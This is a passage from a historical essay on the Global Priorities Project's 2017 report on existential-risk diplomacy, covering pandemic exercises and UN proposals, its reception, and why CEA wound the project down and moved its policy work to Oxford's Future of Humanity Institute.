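The World Health Organization (WHO), Interpol and the international bodies for food and animal health all ran outbreak exercises in 2017. Most covered natural diseases within one country or region. Plans for deliberate attacks usually assumed a known disease. The report called for international plans for severe engineered pandemics, and joint exercises for health and security officials to test them. The two groups would have to cooperate in a real emergency, because the right response depends partly on whether the cause was an attack or a laboratory accident.

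An exercise can be a discussion around a table, a rehearsal of selected tasks, or a full simulation with staff and equipment in the field. The report advised starting with discussions. One encouraging precedent was a smallpox exercise that exposed how badly prepared the United States was. Partly as a result, the US government bought enough vaccine for every citizen in 2002. This shows that an exercise can influence government spending, although getting many governments to act together is harder.

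Trust was the main difficulty. States that plan together may have to reveal their defences, so the authors thought thorough exercises might be possible only among close allies, such as the EU or the Five Eyes intelligence partners. That would leave out many of the countries whose cooperation would matter most in a global outbreak. Linking health with security in WHO's regulations had also caused political controversy. To get around these problems, the authors suggested that a core group of willing states work alongside the formal institutions and report back to them.

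According to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. But negotiators have yet to finish its annex on sharing pathogens, their genetic data and the resulting vaccines. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeat their aim of finishing by May 2027. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates were still discussing in September which pathogens the annex should cover. The UN adopted a political declaration on pandemics, which WHO (2026) welcomed in October.

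HorizonX, a global programme of simulation exercises, is the closest match to the project's proposal. WHO's *Global Launch of HorizonX* (2026) sets its start for 7 December 2026 and gives the same reason for holding exercises as the 2017 report did, which is that having a plan does not mean anyone is ready to carry it out. The programme would fill the gap the report identified only if its exercises included engineered diseases and involved security agencies. Nothing connects HorizonX or the agreement to the 2017 report, and Covid-19 is a far more obvious cause of both.

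### An office, a commissioner and a resolution

The report also called for diplomats to treat existential risk as a subject in its own right. The UN's main framework for reducing disaster risk did not discuss it. The report urged an early start because international attention builds slowly. Experts recognised a serious danger from climate change in the 1950s, but governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988. A ban on blinding laser weapons, though very narrow, took twelve years from first proposal to coming into force.

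The report's options ranged from a General Assembly resolution to a one-day course like the session the team had taught at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The most ambitious was a UN office for existential risk, which could begin as a small team inside an existing agency. Another was to give future generations a political representative. Finland had a parliamentary committee for the future and Wales had a commissioner, but an attempt to create a UN High Commissioner had stalled. The report also considered making it an international crime to recklessly endanger humanity's survival, but advised against pursuing this for the time being, partly because key states had not joined the International Criminal Court.

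*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* was unusually frank about how little these options might achieve. Every option could succeed and still lead to "no tangible results". A weak commissioner could do harm if other departments took the appointment as a reason to stop thinking about the future. There was little evidence on whether the existing national bodies worked. The team hoped the effort might inspire even one senior person to take up the cause, which is plausible but gives a funder no way to tell whether the approach is working.

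The UN has nevertheless moved in this direction. In September 2024 its members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, together with a wider pact that warned of growing existential risks. The UN's disaster risk office, one of the places the authors had suggested for a new team, published a briefing in 2023 on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) is the background review for that briefing, though a briefing and a review fall far short of a permanent office. The review attributes the growing attention to Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and a better understanding of how risks interact. It cites *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* for its definition of a global catastrophe, so the project's work reached people advising the UN, and its vocabulary appears to have spread.

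### Reception and criticism

The project received little public credit for the report. Oxford's announcement attributed it to the Future of Humanity Institute alone, as did the student newspaper Cherwell in *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017). Farquhar told Cherwell that the team intended to keep working with the Finnish government and others to put the recommendations into practice, but the project was closing at the time.

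The most serious criticism is of the school of thought behind the report. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that research on existential risk rests on the values of a small and unrepresentative group. They argue that the usual definition of existential risk measures catastrophe by the loss of a technologically advanced future that most people may not want. They also object to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, and warn that researchers in this tradition could recommend responses that harm humanity. Much of this applies to the 2017 report, which takes its definition from Bostrom and uses the same calculation. Someone who opposes research into cooling the planet could reasonably call it the kind of harmful response that Cremer and Kemp warn about.

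The best reply is that the recommendations do not depend on Bostrom's vision of the future. The authors had also argued from fairness between generations, and Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to worry about human extinction. Even someone who cared only about people alive today would have good reason to run pandemic exercises.

This does not answer the complaint about who made the choices. Everyone at the February workshop came from one of five wealthy Western countries, although the subject was human survival. Participants often rated food reserves low, but people from countries that depend on imported grain might have rated them higher.

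## Why the project was wound down

The Global Priorities Project ended in stages between July 2016 and February 2017. CEA merged it with three of its other teams, then decided not to expand its policy work, and two months later passed most of that work to FHI. Each decision had its own reasons, and CEA did not report in any of them that the policy work had failed.

### The merger of July 2016

CEA's trustees put four of its five teams, including the project, under one management. They left out the careers service 80,000 Hours, which was already the most independent team and had not duplicated the others' work. MacAskill (2016) announced the merger on 23 July in *Some Organisational Changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* and said he would run the combined organisation.

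Keeping the teams apart had let CEA try several approaches at once, keep a controversial message away from a safer one, and take money from donors who liked only one of the projects. By 2016 MacAskill thought the case for separation had weakened. Outsiders treated CEA as a single organisation anyway, and it could find money and recruits more easily than before. Decisions affecting every team went through a committee of their leaders, which he found slow and bureaucratic. He also had more free time, because publicity for his book had died down and he had negotiated a lighter teaching load.

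His example of wasteful overlap was two teams that both supported local effective altruism groups, neither of which was the Global Priorities Project. His case for the merger did not depend on the quality of the project's work, and he wrote that CEA had had "some significant success within policy".

MacAskill then split the project in two. Farquhar kept responsibility for policy, working with Toby Ord, while another team took over "fundamentals", research on how to compare causes and on ideas that might overturn earlier conclusions. Both teams joined a new Special Projects Division, alongside a third that advised wealthy donors. MacAskill thought CEA was "reasonably likely" to play down or drop the project's name. On 15 October, in the comments on MacAskill's September *CEA Update* (2016), CEA confirmed that the project had "fully folded" into the division and that Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt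 were both staying. In early 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) still listed the Finnish report as a Global Priorities Project publication.

The split probably mattered more than the name, because once one team compared problems and another advised officials, CEA could give up one team and keep the other.

In July 2016 it was not yet clear that policy was the area CEA would cut. MacAskill wrote that "recent developments in British politics" had left CEA's policy plans "in flux", and that it might do considerably more policy work or considerably less. He did not name the developments, but the UK had voted to leave the European Union a month earlier and had a new prime minister. CEA did not mention politics when it explained its decision in December, so these developments may only have delayed the decision.

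### The decision not to expand

Farquhar and Ord continued to advise UK officials through the autumn, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, October 2016* (2016). Meanwhile, CEA considered several ways of expanding its policy work and decided against all of them for the time being. In its December fundraising appeal, it put the chance of expanding this work during 2017 at 40%. It said it could not see how to scale the work, might be the wrong organisation for some of it, and could get most of the value by responding to good opportunities as they arose.

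CEA did not explain why the project was difficult to scale. The founders had worried early on about working across too many fields, which suggests that a new researcher could have written more reports but would have had to build relationships from scratch.

FHI's activities help explain the doubt about whether CEA was the right home for the project. During 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, the institute hired Piers Millett, who had been acting head of the UN unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, and Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy. The UK prime minister's office and the Finnish foreign ministry had both consulted FHI. It had specialists in the subjects the project advised on, while CEA was becoming a movement-building organisation.

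Responding to opportunities is a sensible plan for a group that officials already know, but somebody has to maintain the contacts that lead to invitations. Officials also tend to ask for help with problems they already recognise, and the project's main complaint was that governments neglected the risk of extinction. A group that mostly waited to be asked would have found it hard to change that.

CEA wrote in a list of its own mistakes that the project had been "insufficiently focused, leading to fragmented attention and an unclear medium-term trajectory". This suggests that Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt never really settled on one of the models they had set out to test in 2015. By its own account, CEA also lacked focus, having spread its resources across too many projects.

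CEA did not cite a lack of money as a reason for winding down the project. It expected to spend about £1.33 million in 2016, employed the equivalent of 23 full-time staff and was asking donors for at least £2.5 million for 2017. It wanted to grow considerably without expanding its policy work.

### Whether CEA should do policy at all

Readers had questioned CEA's suitability for policy work as soon as MacAskill announced the merger. One commenter on his post argued that anyone who enters politics invites smears. CEA was the movement's flagship, so everyone in effective altruism partly shared its reputation, including people with no say in what it recommended. The commenter suggested doing policy work under another name. The commenter also doubted that the habits that had helped the movement choose charities would transfer to politics, and thought it would be good evidence that they did if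 members won bets about the results of policies more often than equally able outsiders. A week later, another reader asked why smaller organisations could not experiment first.

MacAskill replied the same day. He was also very wary of party politics and wanted the movement to judge policies case by case. He added that he could tell some AI policies would have enormous effects without knowing whether those effects would be good or bad. But he thought politics was "perhaps the single biggest lever in the world", and that ruling it out from the start would narrow the options far too quickly. He agreed that CEA had to think carefully about which names it used.

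Another reader defended CEA, arguing that it had contacts in the major parties and could stick to subjects where ideology matters less, such as aid effectiveness and risky technology. This is a fair description of most of the project's work, but staying neutral is hard. MacAskill had cited support for EU immigration as a policy that once looked clearly good but then contributed to Brexit. A reader of his reply objected that he could not write a paragraph against partisanship without being partisan.

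MacAskill made a good case that somebody in the movement should work on policy, but he did less to show that CEA should do it, which was the critics' main doubt. The project's separate name had already given CEA some of the distance the critics wanted, and MacAskill was proposing to drop that name. Moving the work to FHI restored the distance, because a university research group can advise a government without appearing to speak for a movement. When CEA questioned whether it was the right organisation for the work, it did not say whether it was thinking of reputation or only of expertise.

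### The move to FHI

In December 2016 CEA won a place on the programme for non-profits at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley organisation that trains and funds start-ups. By February it had a narrower plan. Its goals for the first quarter of 2017, which did not include advising governments, were to test a new donation platform, work out how to evaluate its own activities and improve its relations with the rest of the movement.

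On 13 February 2017 William MacAskill reported that Farquhar was "moving across the hall" to FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) explains that CEA also dissolved the Special Projects Division that month. CEA moved its policy work on existential and technological risks to FHI and closed the donor-advice project, passing some of that work to Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to promise donations. The fundamentals team became more independent but kept CEA's sponsorship, and Cotton-Barratt joined part-time to lead its research.

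CEA said it had given up advising donors because the team had moved less money than expected and its research had added too little to what GiveWell and its partner, the Open Philanthropy Project, were already doing. It made no comparable criticism of the policy work, and referred readers to the December review. FHI counted it an achievement that MPs had cited the project's written evidence when they recommended a standing commission on AI.

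That is good evidence that CEA did not consider the policy work a failure, but it does not come close to showing that the work succeeded. When CEA moved the policy work out, it was still building the models it needed to compare its activities. Years later, CEA acknowledged in *Mistakes we've made* that it had run too many projects between 2016 and 2020 and had not always published detailed evaluations of those it stopped. It also had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and its priorities changed often.

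The project's broader aim of helping governments compare all their priorities may also have been lost in the transfer. CEA said that FHI would take on existential and technological risks, but it did not say who would continue the broader work. Ord had been meeting senior officials at the Department for International Development, so some of the advice on foreign aid may have continued through him.

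Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, awarded CEA $2.5 million in March 2017. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2017), which explained the grant that August, mentioned "some reservations about the value of the research component" of CEA's work. These reservations were about CEA's research as a whole and did not single out the project. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they might follow up on whether CEA was putting compelling arguments to decision-makers and getting results, although most of the policy work had left CEA by then. CEA had been applying for the grant in January, so it may have known of these doubts when it broke up the division, but neither organisation linked the doubts to the breakup.

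### Where the people and the work went

At FHI, Farquhar kept working with the Finnish government. By mid-2017 they had formed three working groups, on pandemic preparedness, awareness of existential risk and geoengineering, and were drafting a white paper. But the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) also announced that Farquhar was leaving to study for a doctorate at Oxford, though he expected to keep collaborating closely. The policy work had therefore lost its full-time leader within months of the move. Farquhar went into machine learning and has worked on Google DeepMind's safety team since 2022, according to *Sebastian Farquhar*, a profile by OATML, his Oxford research group.

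Cotton-Barratt stayed in research. In the spring of 2017 he led a workshop on what people could do quickly if AI advanced much faster than expected. By April 2018 he was a research fellow at FHI, and Wiblin and Harris noted that he was recruiting for a two-year programme for new researchers. He is now a research consultant, and in 2026 he has co-written a series of articles on how AI might help people reason and coordinate better.

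FHI's advice to governments did not depend on either of them. Millett briefed the World Health Organization in 2017 on which pathogens to prioritise, and FHI's *Archived Papers* include a 2020 proposal by Nelson and Lewis for a UK national institute for biological security. In 2021 Ord proposed reorganising how the British government handles extreme risks.

*Three lines of defence*, Ord's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at very roughly one in six. Ord described the figures behind this as rough personal estimates, the largest being one in ten for AI that does not share human aims. He proposed eight units of two to six civil servants inside government departments to manage particular risks day to day. A new Deputy National Security Adviser would hold the departments to account, and an independent institute with a staff of 13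 would audit the whole system. The structure would cost £4.12 million a year, plus another £4.14 million a year for initial changes. Ord said philanthropists might contribute around £5 million.

This was far more specific than the sixteen proposals in the 2014 brief that Ord had helped to write. He gave each unit a department, a list of possible projects and a budget broken down by civil service grade. One unit would have taken up two of the project's old concerns, the Treasury's discount rate and reform of the National Security Risk Assessment, which was built on a ranking that Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt had advised on. Ord attached research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, which found that the assessment still left out low-probability and emerging risks. The government's most recent public register of risks had put the toll from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100 deaths. Whatever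 officials had done with the project's advice, their methods for assessing risk in the year before Covid-19 still gave little weight to the kind of disaster that most concerned the project.

In February 2022 Ord published another paper on British resilience, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Angus Mercer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank in Whitehall. The think tank's *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022) presents the paper as an opportunity to prepare the country for long-term dangers, including AI and biological threats. Unlike the project, the think tank works full-time on one family of risks and is based close to the officials it advises.

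FHI itself closed in April 2024, after almost twenty years. Money does not seem to have been the main problem, since Open Philanthropy alone had given it more than $20 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate, but his institute couldn't survive* attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles at the university, citing a final report by Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI for many years. Sandberg (2024) called the report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph and warned that it was neither unbiased nor complete.
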